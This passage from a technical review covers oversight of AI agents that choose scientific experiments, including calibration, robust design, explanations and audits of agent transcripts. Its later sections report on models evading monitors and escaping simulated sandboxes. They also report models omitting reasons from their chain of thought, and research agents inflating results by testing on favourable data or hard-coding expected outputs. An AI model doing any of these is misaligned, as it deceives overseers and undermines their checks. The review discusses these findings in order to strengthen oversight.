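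The agent's wrong uncertainty also leads to a worse decision. Without any test, buying the more expensive purifier had an expected payoff of $25,000. A plant that trusts the agent buys it only after a positive result, which brings in $20,000 on average, $5,000 less than buying it without testing.

An agent this badly calibrated cannot detect the problem from its own scores, because it computes EIG entirely from the model that is wrong.

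### Wrong assumptions about noise and smoothness

A Gaussian process that assumes too little noise can overrate a noisy measurement more than tenfold, as in the example of the enzyme with 4 °C of noise. It also has to assume how quickly outcomes change from one design to the next. Suppose that enzymes' heat tolerances have a standard deviation of 8 °C, and that the model treats two similar enzymes as half as far apart as they are. If the correlation is e^(−distance²) and the true distance is 1, the model assumes a correlation of 0.78 when the real figure is 0.37.

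After an exact measurement of one enzyme, the model predicts the other with a stated standard deviation of 5.0 °C. But its errors have a standard deviation of 8.1 °C, so its 95% intervals contain the true value only 77% of the time. Ignoring the measurement would have reduced the standard deviation of the errors slightly, to 8.0 °C.

This kind of overconfidence also interferes with steering. In the earlier comparison of three enzymes, UCB with √β at 1 preferred the uncertain candidate B to the safe candidate A. If the model's σ were half the correct value for every enzyme, A would score 61.5 and B would score 61. The agent would choose A, as if someone had halved √β, but the overseer's screen would still show √β as 1. A model that assumes too little smoothness overstates its uncertainty, so the agent runs experiments whose outcomes it could already have predicted.

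### Explanations missing from the list

Better settings cannot help when the model is misspecified, meaning that no settings would make it match the real process. Suppose carbon deposits, which the agent has never considered as a cause, are blocking the catalyst and making the impurity test come out positive 70% of the time. The agent multiplies its odds on the impurity by 9 after each positive result and divides them by 9 after each negative one. After seven positives and three negatives, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the wrong cause.

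More data would strengthen the mistake. If 70 of 100 tests came back positive, neither listed cause could plausibly explain the result, since one predicts about 90 positives and the other about 10. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed causes with each other, so the agent would treat the result as overwhelming evidence for the impurity.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* shows how training on an incomplete list can damage an agent. AR-BED rewards a language model for asking questions that are informative about a fixed list of animals. The researchers trained one copy on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, then told both to guess animals in general. With the mammal list, "Is it a mammal?" earned a reward of about zero because the answer was always yes, even though the question is very useful for telling animals apart in general.

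The copy trained on mammals did significantly worse than the broadly trained copy on 25 animals that were not mammals, and also worse than the model before any training. It did worse than the broadly trained copy even on 25 new mammals, which suggests that a model trained on a varied list also learns distinctions that are useful within a single group.

### Data that hide the error

An agent that chooses its own data can miss the results that would show that its model is wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, test this with a curve, y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², and a model that can only fit straight lines. Suppose people want predictions for x between 0 and 4. For a straight line, the most informative measurements are at the two ends, where the curve equals 1. The agent therefore fits a flat line at 1, although the curve reaches 3 in the middle.

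With noise of 0.3 and ten measurements at each end, the agent would report a standard deviation of 0.07 for the middle of the line, where its prediction is off by 2. It has no reason to measure there, because a straight-line model's uncertainty is always lowest between its data points. Because of where the agent measured, the average squared error over the range is 2.13, about six times the 0.36 of the best possible straight line.

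Tang and colleagues split the error of any such model into parts:

total error = misspecification + estimation + 2 × interaction

Misspecification is the average squared gap between the truth and the best version of the model, and more data cannot reduce it. Estimation is the average squared gap between that best version and the one the agent has learned. Interaction is the average product of the two signed gaps. It is positive when both gaps push predictions the same way, which amplifies the error, and negative when they partly cancel. In the example, misspecification is 0.36, estimation is 1.78 and interaction is 0. Interaction is always zero for straight-line models but can be nonzero for curved ones.

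They also prove an upper limit on the error. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio, across all kinds of cases, between a kind's share of the cases people care about and its share of the data. If one enzyme family makes up 20% of the cases of interest and 2% of the experiments, that ratio is at least 10. More data shrinks one term in the limit but does not change the misspecification term. The proof covers models that fit the training data as closely as possible. The agents in the tests instead averaged over many parameter values, so the theorem does not guarantee the limit for them and serves only as motivation.

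Tang and colleagues' score, R-IDeA, multiplies EIG by two factors. One rises when a design makes the data more representative of the cases of interest, and the other rises where a second model, trained to fit the data while disagreeing with the first, predicts a different result. They use that disagreement to find designs where both gaps act in the same direction, so that a measurement there should reduce the total error. People have to supply the cases of interest and set how much each factor counts, and Tang and colleagues warn that changing one setting also affects the other properties.

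R-IDeA predicted better than plain EIG and random choice in three simulated problems with wrong models: the curve, a search for hidden sound sources, and the timing of blood samples after a drug dose. The reasons are less clear, since in the last two problems R-IDeA's data were the least representative of any method's. In the curve problem the interaction is zero, so its advantage must have come from smaller estimation error.

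A later comparison was also less favourable to R-IDeA. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, two of whom had worked on R-IDeA, tested it on a drug-dosing problem with outliers or noise of a different kind from what the model assumed. Its errors were so much larger than the other methods' that they left it off the graph. A method that copes with a wrong curve may not cope with wrong assumptions about noise, so laboratories should test a method on the kind of error they expect.

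### Choosing experiments with a model that may be wrong

An agent uses its model twice, to choose an experiment and to interpret the result. Barlas and colleagues try to protect both steps by replacing the outcome probability in Bayes' rule with a loss, which measures how badly a value of θ fits the result:

new belief ∝ prior × e^(−ω × loss)

The learning rate, ω, sets how much each result counts. If ω is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, this is the ordinary Bayes' rule. With ω at 0.18, a positive impurity test would take the chemist's agent from even odds to 60% instead of 90%, which is the right confidence for the unreliable test. Other losses reduce the influence of surprising results. One gives a result a weight of

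1 / (1 + (distance from the expected value / c)²)

so a result three times c from the expected value gets a tenth of the weight of one that matches it. The agent then chooses designs by the Gibbs expected information gain, which averages the gain over possible outcomes and gives less weight to those that the loss treats as suspect.

In a simulated search for two objects, with 30 measurements and some corrupted data, this method predicted better than standard EIG, but not when the noise model was only slightly wrong. In the drug problem, where half the measurements could be outliers, it was often the best method when the model was wrong. When the model was correct, it did worse than standard EIG because it learned more slowly. Using the robust method only to interpret the data, and standard EIG to choose experiments, did worse than using the robust method for both, so choosing experiments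 robustly also helped.

The method ensures that choice and interpretation follow the same rule, but it sets no limit on the error. Someone also has to choose ω before any data exist, and the best-performing loss needs three more settings. In the drug problem, one loss with a badly chosen ω made predictions worse as more data arrived.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* offers a stronger guarantee by treating the choice of experiment as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The experimenter sets a probability for running each design. Nature sees these probabilities, but not which design the experimenter draws, and picks the process that generates the results so as to make the experiments least informative. A budget limits how far this process can depart, on average, from the experimenter's model, because otherwise nature would make the results unrelated to θ and the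 information would always be zero. The experimenter chooses the probabilities that give the most information in the worst case.

A number α between 0 and 1 expresses the experimenter's trust in the model, and a larger budget for nature means a smaller α. The agent updates its beliefs with

new belief ∝ prior × p(y | θ, d)^α

which has the same effect as lowering ω in the simplest version of the previous method. With α at 0.5, the impurity test's score falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits, and a positive result raises the probability of an impurity to 75%. When α is close to 1, the score is roughly EIG minus a penalty for designs whose information gain varies widely from one outcome to another.

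The guarantee covers every process within the budget. But nobody can tell beforehand whether the real process falls within it, so choosing α remains a matter of judgement. A small α may also make the designs overly cautious.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. One was fitting a straight line to data with more extreme values than the model predicted. The other was an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups, where results varied more than the model predicted. The table gives the typical error in the estimates.

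| Problem | Choice of designs | Ordinary update (α = 1) | Best robust setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Random | 0.682 | 0.462 |
| Straight line | Highest score | 0.257 | 0.247 |
| A/B test | Random | 0.109 | 0.090 |
| A/B test | Highest score | 0.106 | 0.071 |

In the straight-line example, choosing good designs mattered far more than robustness. In the A/B test, standard EIG was hardly better than choosing designs at random, and the robust score cut the error by a third.

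That improvement came with a strange design in which, at low values of α, the robust score put all 100 subjects in the same group. This reduced the average error across the two success rates, but a trial meant to compare the groups would provide no new data about one of them. At the same values of α, the Gibbs score put 30 to 39 subjects in the group that the robust score left empty, and had a slightly higher average error. An overseer should therefore check the designs that a robust method proposes before relying on its error figures.

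The same simulations tested calibration directly. With the ordinary update, the agent's stated intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Lowering α brought coverage closer to the stated levels but sometimes made the intervals too wide.

### When the measurement is wrong

In the examples so far, the results themselves have been sound. In the A-Lab, software also interpreted the measurements. Robots mixed and heated powders and recorded how the products scattered X-rays. An algorithm then judged from the pattern whether the target material had formed and, if it hadn't, adjusted the recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

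Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials were new. They re-examined the 36 that the original paper classed as full successes and found at least one error in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly, and 3 of the materials were already in the standard crystal database.

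The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned the arrangement of atoms. The target was a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, fixed positions, but a known material has the same metals mixed at random over those positions. For a magnesium–nickel oxide, the ordered version should produce an extra peak in the X-ray diffraction pattern, but that peak was missing. For an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, the two versions have almost identical patterns, so X-ray diffraction has an EIG of nearly zero as a test between them, like the chemist's uninformative test.

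One possible explanation, a randomly mixed crystal, was also missing from the start because the targets came from a database of computed materials that contains no such crystals. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every claim of a new material against the known materials that could have formed under the same conditions.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues write that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and they have replaced the word with "inorganic" in the title. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and report that the platform was right in 36 of its 40 claimed successes and that the other 4 were inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The A-Lab's team has withdrawn the broad claim of novelty but still defends most of the identifications that Leeman and colleagues rejected. According to Chemistry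 World, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, said in December 2023 that a human could do a higher-quality analysis, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

A mistaken success affects more than the published list. The agent stops trying to make that target and, if it learns from past recipes, treats a failed recipe as a good example. If specialists can still disagree about a pattern years later, the software should record the probability that the target formed and let people decide which cases need a second kind of measurement.

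*Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) describes a related problem, which is that the optimiser may not receive important information from an experiment. A Gaussian process usually learns from a single number per experiment, but instruments produce spectra or images. Software therefore reduces each spectrum to a number, such as the wavelength of its highest peak. In one of the paper's examples, two materials with peaks at 415 and 418 nanometres look nearly identical to the optimiser, although their full spectra show that the materials are markedly different.

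Their remedy is a second Gaussian process that predicts the quality of the raw data for each design. In the first test, software scored each simulated spectrum by its similarity to a clean reference, and the main optimiser could choose only designs with a predicted similarity of at least 0.3. Over 50 steps, an ordinary optimiser took many measurements in a region where the researchers had added heavy noise. The optimiser with the second Gaussian process avoided that region and approached the correct parameters sooner.

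In the second test, the researchers distorted the spectra for settings between 0.3 and 0.6, and an expert rated the latest nine spectra from 1 to 10 after every nine experiments. The second model used these ratings to locate the bad region between 0.3 and 0.59. This uses an expert's time efficiently, because each rating also affects the choice among similar designs that the expert never sees.

However, the filter keeps the optimiser away from regions where spectra look unlike the reference, whether the instrument failed or the material is new. The optimiser collects no more data in a region it has excluded, so a mistaken exclusion can last for the rest of the campaign. Checking similarity to a reference would also have helped little with the A-Lab's lead oxide, because its pattern matched the expected one.

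### Checks that an overseer can run

The most basic check is coverage. Before each experiment, the software computes a 95% interval for the measurement, and the overseer counts how many results fall inside. Each of SAMPLE's agents chose 60 experiments, so a calibrated model should miss about three times. It would miss seven or more times in only about 3% of campaigns, so seven misses would be good reason to distrust the intervals. The intervals have to account for measurement noise, or that noise will look like overconfidence. The overseer should also check their width, because any model can achieve high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. Coverage matters even more if the intervals are also used to decide which experiments are safe to run.

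Predictions are a fair test of the agent's uncertainty only if the software logs them before the results arrive, because a model already fitted to a result will seem to have predicted it. If the agent uses a language model that states probabilities, the overseer can group the logged predictions by probability and check how often the predicted outcomes happened. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 45 of every 50 outcomes assigned a 90% probability will have happened.

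Coverage can look perfect if the overseer counts only experiments that the agent chose. The straight-line agent measures only at the two ends of the curve, where its predictions are accurate. Its error is more than twice the noise over 84% of the range, so even one or two control experiments, chosen at random from all the designs people care about and allow, would probably reveal a problem.

Smaller regions of error take more controls to find. If the model is wrong about a tenth of the designs, six controls in a campaign of 60 have a 47% chance of including at least one of those designs, and a 90% chance requires 22 controls. The model can also learn from the controls once the overseer has compared them with the predictions. In the cases where BALD did worse than random choice, the controls would have been better experiments than the ones BALD chose.

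None of these checks can detect an error that the model shares with an instrument or the software that reads it. To detect such an error, the overseer needs samples with known answers. Suppose the chemist runs the impurity test on 20 catalysts whose cause of failure is already certain. A test that is right 90% of the time would get 14 or fewer correct in only about 1% of such trials, while a test that is right 60% of the time would score that low in 87% of them.

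Recalibration then corrects the agent's estimates using the record. If the impurity test gets 12 of the 20 known cases right, the chemist can estimate its accuracy at roughly 60%. The agent will then score the test at 0.03 bits and run the 75% test instead. People can also use the record to set ω or α, which they would otherwise have to guess. If a Gaussian process's 95% intervals contain only 80% of the results and the errors follow a normal distribution, multiplying every σ by about 1.5 would restore both the 95% coverage and the intended effect of √β.

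A language model can give evidence too little weight in one setting and too much in another, so a single correction factor may not work, and each kind of question needs its own record. Recalibration also cannot add an explanation that the agent hasn't considered. If carbon deposits are blocking the catalyst and the chemist lowers the test's assumed accuracy to 70%, the agent will still be 97% sure that the impurity is the cause after seven positives and three negatives. Someone has to notice that neither of the agent's two explanations fits the results and add a third.

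## Explaining and recording why an experiment was chosen

An explanation is most useful when the overseer gets it before the run and can check it within minutes. For example, a chemist can add a missing cause, such as carbon deposits, only after seeing the agent's list of possible causes, and the addition helps most before the robots have used up the sample. After the run, people need a fuller record of who decided what and on which evidence.

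### What to show before a run

As with BED-LLM, the overseer should see the rival hypotheses and the outcome each one predicts, so that a specialist can check them for omissions and mistakes. Splitting the score into parts shows which questions the test would help answer. The overseer can use the runner-up to judge how much information the laboratory would lose by overruling the agent. The overseer also needs to know which result would change the plan, because if none would, the experiment may not be worth running.

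All of this fits in a short record. Suppose the chemist has given carbon deposits a probability of 10%, and an impurity and heat 45% each. The plant is still considering the more expensive purifier, on which it would lose $50,000 unless an impurity is the cause.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed design | Impurity test on one sample of the failed catalyst |
| Hypotheses | Impurity 45%, heat damage 45%, carbon deposits 10% |
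| Chance of a positive result | 90% if impurity, 10% if heat, 70% if carbon |
| Score | 0.49 bits: 0.22 for impurity, 0.26 for heat, 0.01 for carbon |
| Runner-up | Burn off any carbon and weigh the catalyst: 0.30 bits |
| Result that would change the plan | Negative (48% likely): the plant would not buy the purifier |
| Result that would cast doubt on the list | Four positives in ten repeats |

The parts of the score come from the formula for EIG, which is a sum over hypotheses. Each hypothesis θ contributes

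part(θ) = p(θ) × average of log₂ [ p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d) ]

where the average runs over the results that θ predicts. This is the amount by which the test should raise the logarithm of the hypothesis's probability if it is true, weighted by the chance that it is. Here almost the whole score comes from telling an impurity apart from heat, so a chemist who suspects carbon can see at once that this test will hardly help.

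The record also shows how much the choice depends on the chemist's 10% estimate. The runner-up's score assumes that the catalyst loses weight 95% of the time if it has carbon deposits and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the chemist thought all three causes equally likely, the runner-up would score 0.65 bits and the impurity test only 0.38. The last row is there in case the true cause is none of the three. Four or fewer positives would occur less than 5% of the time if an impurity or carbon were to blame, and four or more would occur about 1% of the time if heat were to blame.

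BED-LLM already computes most of these entries, so software could fill in the record. For an amortised policy, a separate program would have to calculate them.

### Dividing a score among the settings

An agent searching for the best design often works from an acquisition score that depends on many settings at once, rather than a list of hypotheses. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) presents ShapleyBO, which divides that score among the settings. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players according to what each contributes.

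Let v(S) be the average score when the settings in group S take their proposed values and the others vary. With p settings in total, the share of setting j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of settings in S, and S runs over every group that leaves out j. In effect, the formula fixes the settings one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in score when j's turn comes.

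Take an invented reaction with two settings, scored by UCB with √β at 2.

| Settings fixed at their proposed values | Predicted yield, μ | Uncertainty, σ | Score, μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Temperature | 52 | 5 | 62 |
| Acidity | 42 | 8 | 58 |
| Both | 58 | 9 | 76 |

Fixing temperature raises the score by 12 if done first and by 18 if done second, so temperature's share is the average, 15. The gains for acidity are 8 and 14, so its share is 11. The two shares add up to the 26 points by which the proposal beats the average design.

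Shapley values also add up across the terms of a score, so the software can calculate them separately for μ and 2σ. This shows how much each setting contributes to exploitation (seeking a good result) and to exploration (reducing uncertainty). Temperature gets 14 points from the prediction and 1 from uncertainty, while acidity gets 4 and 7. So the agent chose this temperature mainly for its predicted yield and this acidity mainly because its effect is uncertain. A chemist who knows that the product breaks down in acid can then object specifically to the choice of acidity.

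Subtracting the runner-up's Shapley values from the proposal's would show which settings put the proposal ahead, because the differences add up to the gap between the two scores. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024) describes CoExBO, a system that shows people the values for two candidates before they choose one. The number of groups of settings in the calculation grows quickly, from 32 for five settings to more than a million for 20, so software has to estimate the values from a sample when there are many settings.

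Rodemann and colleagues first checked the method on functions whose answers they knew. In one, two settings affected both the outcome and the noise, but the first had much more influence on the noise and the second had much more influence on the outcome. The agent minimised a score that rewarded epistemic uncertainty and penalised noise. Over 30 runs of 60 steps, the first setting contributed an average of −87 by avoiding noise and −48 by improving the predicted outcome, where negative numbers are favourable. The second contributed 0.2 and −158 respectively. This breakdown matched how the researchers had built the function. They also proposed a separate term for uncertainty about the model itself, but so far it works only for problems with a single setting.

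They then tested whether the explanations help a team choose better values for two settings on an exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back during lifting. The preferences came from 15 real people, but the team's "human" was a second optimiser that started with 90 data points, compared with the agent's 3. It overruled a proposal when the agent's balance between the two settings, measured by Shapley values, differed too much from its own. This team did better than the agent alone, the simulated human alone and teams with other rules for stepping in. The advantage was statistically significant for 10 of the 15 people. When the simulated human was given much less knowledge, every team did worse than the agent alone. These explanations seem to help someone who already knows more than the agent, though nobody has yet shown this with real overseers in this task.

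A Shapley breakdown can also mislead even when it is exact, because it divides whatever score the surrogate model produces. If σ is half what it should be, the share for exploration will be too small.

### Rules for a whole region

People who take over an optimiser's results often want to know which settings they can safely change. TNTRules (for "tune" and "no tune"), introduced by Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024) in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, turns the final surrogate model into a short list of rules. It works as follows:

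1. The software samples designs evenly across the whole space and records the Gaussian process's prediction and uncertainty for each. It can't rely on the experiments already run, because they cluster around the good designs.
2. It groups similar designs into a tree, repeatedly merging the closest groups.
3. It keeps a merged group only if the predictions inside it vary by less than a set threshold.
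4. It turns each group into a rule. The "if" part gives the lowest and highest value of each setting in the group, and the "then" part gives the range of outcomes, extended by two standard deviations.
5. It ranks the rules and discards the low scorers. Half of the ranking depends on how likely the model thinks it is that the region contains an optimum, and the rest on how much of the space and the sampled data the rule covers.
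6. It tests how sensitive the outcome is to each setting and sorts the settings into those to tune and those to leave alone.

For a small neural network, the result was advice to leave four settings unchanged, try a batch size other than 64, and look for a better number of training rounds between 19 and 49.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured correctness by sampling designs inside each rule and checking whether the Gaussian process's prediction fell in the stated range. On five mathematical test functions, TNTRules needed one to four rules, with correctness of 98% or 99%, while a standard rule-learning method produced 1,000 rules. On six neural network tuning tasks, TNTRules needed 3 to 23 rules, with correctness from 81% to 100%. These figures measure agreement with the surrogate model. A rule extracted from the straight-line model in the previous section would match that model by predicting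 a flat outcome of about 1, even though the real curve reaches 3.

The method explains a finished search and gives no reason for the next experiment. But it needs only a fitted Gaussian process, so a laboratory could run it between rounds of experiments to show an overseer what the agent currently believes about each region.

A follow-up study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), tested these explanations by asking 213 participants to adjust a simulated machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The machine had six settings, some of them fixed for each egg, and participants had five tries per egg. They cooked three eggs with only the optimiser's recommended values, then three more with an explanation as well. One group saw the explanation as a bar chart, another as a rule and the third as a sentence.

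Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54% with one. They also needed fewer tries, reported less mental effort and trusted the system slightly more. The three explanation formats worked about equally well, which suggests that a laboratory can use whichever is easiest to produce.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the explanations somewhat. Everyone cooked without them first, so practice may account for part of the gain. The explanations also contained information that the recommended values lacked. For an ostrich egg, the recommended yolk-to-white ratio was 0.8 and the right value was 0.7, but the explanation gave 0.6 to 0.7 as the range to search. The study shows that people can follow good advice in any of three formats, but it didn't test whether they notice bad advice, which an overseer also has to do. More trust would be harmful if it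 made people less likely to look for errors.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Shapley values and rules come from the model that made the choice, so anyone with the saved data and software can recalculate them. A language model's rationale is generated text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons it gives determined the choice. The model might pick an experiment because it resembles a familiar one, then write a sound scientific case for it. Even if that case is correct, the overseer can't rely on it to predict what the agent will choose next time.

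A language model can also put a computed explanation into words. In the egg study, GPT-4 wrote the sentences from TNTRules' output and a template, and the researchers checked them against the facts. Mistakes in such sentences are easy to find because readers can compare them with the computed explanation.

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, can reveal more than a justification written afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but accepts that some will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor may not last. Recent tests support this last concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026,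 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Many choices between experiments take less thought than such problems, so a model could settle on a design before writing anything about it.

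Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. Models can therefore omit a reason, but AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

Monitoring only an agent's actions also has limits. In another test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of the rounds, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all rounds. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that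 required the most complex actions. A laboratory has good reason to record both the actions and the reasoning, since each may reveal something the other doesn't.

Penalising what a model writes could make its written reasoning less informative. Suppose a laboratory lowers an agent's reward whenever its rationale admits to choosing an experiment because the result was easy to predict. The agent can avoid the penalty by choosing better experiments or by leaving out the admission, and the second may be much easier to learn. The overseer would then see fewer admissions and might wrongly conclude that the problem had been fixed. It is safer to penalise the choice itself, using a check that doesn't depend on the rationale.

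An overseer can test a rationale by changing the fact it cites and checking whether the agent's choice changes. Suppose Sara, the agent that works with a statistical optimiser, overrides one of the optimiser's proposals and writes that the temperature would boil the solvent. The overseer gives several copies of Sara the original history, and several others the same history with a solvent that boils at a much higher temperature. Each group needs several copies because language models vary from run to run. If the second group overrides the proposal as often as the first, the boiling point probably wasn't the reason. The test takes too long to run on every experiment, but a laboratory could use it on a random sample and on the choices with the most serious consequences.

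### Faults that finished papers hide

Most laboratory records contain the actions an instrument took and the data it produced, but rarely decision provenance, meaning who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action and what evidence they used. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of what goes wrong when decision provenance is missing.

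Kalinin and colleagues reconstructed the history of microscope experiments from the instrument's events, but could not fully recover the reasons for the decisions. A laboratory therefore has to record its reasons when it makes decisions. Luo and colleagues studied AI systems that carry out whole research projects and found that faults in the work were often hard to detect in the final manuscript. Auditors did substantially better when they had the full logs and code.

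Kim and colleagues gave open research problems to leading AI agents. Most of the papers the agents produced reported results that the researchers could not trace to the logs. The researchers found some likely causes in the logs, such as agents checking their own work too leniently. Zhong and colleagues found that agents asked to improve scientific machine-learning models inflated their results when they could score their own work. Some tested on a favourable part of the data, and others wrote the expected outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues then had one separate agent score the results on held-out data and another check each claimed gain against the log.

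A paper or summary written by the agent is a poor basis for oversight, even when it reads well, because the agent could leave things out. For the same reason, the agent should not decide what goes into the log.

### Auditing a team of agents at an X-ray source

Luthra and colleagues kept the full transcripts of their experiments and tried to reconstruct every decision. They worked at a synchrotron, which produces intense X-rays, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. By choosing which spot on a film to measure next, they aimed to map films of nanoparticles that pack into ordered patterns.

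One scientist directed VISION-CC, a team of language-model agents that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code. A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks for four specialist agents. The operator controlled the instrument, the analyst processed the X-ray images, a third agent managed the Gaussian process that picked the next spot to measure, and the writer produced plots and reports. The control, analysis and selection ran on established scientific software, which the agents configured and wrote code to connect.

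This arrangement needs two kinds of explanation. The acquisition function explains why each spot was chosen, and a Shapley breakdown could divide its score into separate contributions. But people and agents also chose the acquisition function, the noise model and where to search, and the reasons for those choices can be found only in the transcripts.

The team ran three sessions, with more than 50 active hours in all:

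- In the first, it looked for the places where nanorods stood upright, and partway through it added a second objective. It also mapped another material, switching from expected improvement to UCB.
- In the second, it used UCB to find the strongest signal in one region. It then switched to a score that favours uncertain spots where the predicted signal changes fastest, in order to trace the region's edge.
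- In the third, it mapped the orientation of two packing patterns that overlap in most of the film.

Setup took 100 to 133 minutes per session. Earlier experiments at the same instrument had needed about six hours and usually three experts.

After the sessions, an audit program built on Claude Opus 5.5 analyzed the transcripts. It first labelled the purpose of each message with the sender hidden. Two separate passes then extracted every idea, decision, finding and correction, and two of three verifiers had to confirm anything that only one pass found. Next, the program linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it, and each correction to the original error, the participant who caught it and the one who fixed it. Each link also needed two votes out of three. Finally, the program traced which decisions led to code changes and which of those changes produced results.

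| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 467 | 696 | 470 |
| Made by the scientist | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Made by the lead agent | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Drawing on another participant's ideas or evidence | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors first caught by the scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Corrections involving two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |

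The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the decisions, roughly 11 an hour. In 41% to 56% of those decisions, the scientist adopted an idea from the lead agent. A person who mostly chooses among an agent's proposals has less influence than their share of decisions suggests. However, about half or more of the scientist's own ideas led to changes in the code, compared with 36% to 45% of the lead agent's.

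Most corrections involved more than one participant in introducing, catching and fixing the error. A single participant did all three in only 7% to 13% of cases. The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, often by looking at the plots. In one case, the scientist had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm and the lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the code did not apply it properly. The plot showed the measurements still falling on a 0.05 mm grid, which a record of the settings alone would not have revealed. The agent managing the Gaussian process then fixed the problem.

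The agents also corrected the scientist. They found a wrong data folder, a measurement position in the X-ray pattern that was off by a factor of ten, and an inaccurate distance to the detector. In the second session, the lead agent had a smaller working memory, and the software condensed its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialists then corrected many of its statements about their programs. An agent that has lost part of its history cannot reliably explain its earlier reasons, but a reader can still find them in the stored transcript.

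### How far to trust the audit

Luthra and colleagues found that the audit program's two raters agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's κ of at least 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, both raters were the same model with differently worded instructions, so they could easily share mistakes.

Comparisons with people and with two OpenAI models are more informative. On the purpose of 60 messages, which deliberately included hard cases, the program agreed with the two human annotators about as much as they agreed with each other (0.44 and 0.48, compared with 0.47). The annotators agreed even less about whether a message involved judgement or merely passed something on, so the study's estimate that 61% to 67% of messages involved judgement is rough.

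Luthra and colleagues also checked whole chains of events, and counted a chain as correct only if every link and name in it was right.

| Checker | Correction chains confirmed | Decision chains confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 330 of 392 (84%) | 390 of 450 (87%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 310 of 392 (79%) | 377 of 450 (84%) |

The overall findings hold up well when the researchers count only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed. By that count, 58% to 70% of corrections still involved several participants, and 37% to 46% of decisions still drew on someone else's input. The data come from one scientist, one instrument and one set of agents, so the shares might be quite different in another laboratory.

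The audit is much less reliable for a single decision. If roughly one chain in six contains an error, an overseer investigating a damaged sample cannot accept the program's account of who ordered what without checking it. Reading everything is not practical either, because the third session alone produced about 2.6 million tokens, which would take a person more than 100 hours to read. The audit works better as an index that the overseer can use to find the few messages and code changes that matter and read the originals.

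The transcripts also show only what the agents wrote to one another, not how they arrived at it. Still, messages that other participants must act on are easier to check than a rationale written only for the overseer. If the lead agent asks for a new noise model, the code and the next measurements change, and each step leaves its own record. The transcripts include the scientist's authorisation for each change.

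If a laboratory also saved a short decision record before each run, it would have less to reconstruct afterwards. The record would contain the hypotheses, predictions and runner-up experiment, written down before anyone knew the result, so the audit program would only have to infer what happened between records.

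## How people can redirect the choice of experiments

An overseer who reads a decision record and disagrees with the proposed experiment can intervene at several points in the algorithm. The table ranks five controls by how much of the later search they affect, from most to least.

| Control | Where it enters the algorithm | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | The target quantity, or the outcome to optimise | Every later score |
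| Say where good designs are likely to be | A factor that multiplies each score | Early choices most |
| State preferences between designs | A second model, combined with the surrogate model | Scores of similar designs |
| Choose from a short list | The final step, after scoring | One experiment |
| Veto | The list of candidates | One design, unless the veto covers similar ones |

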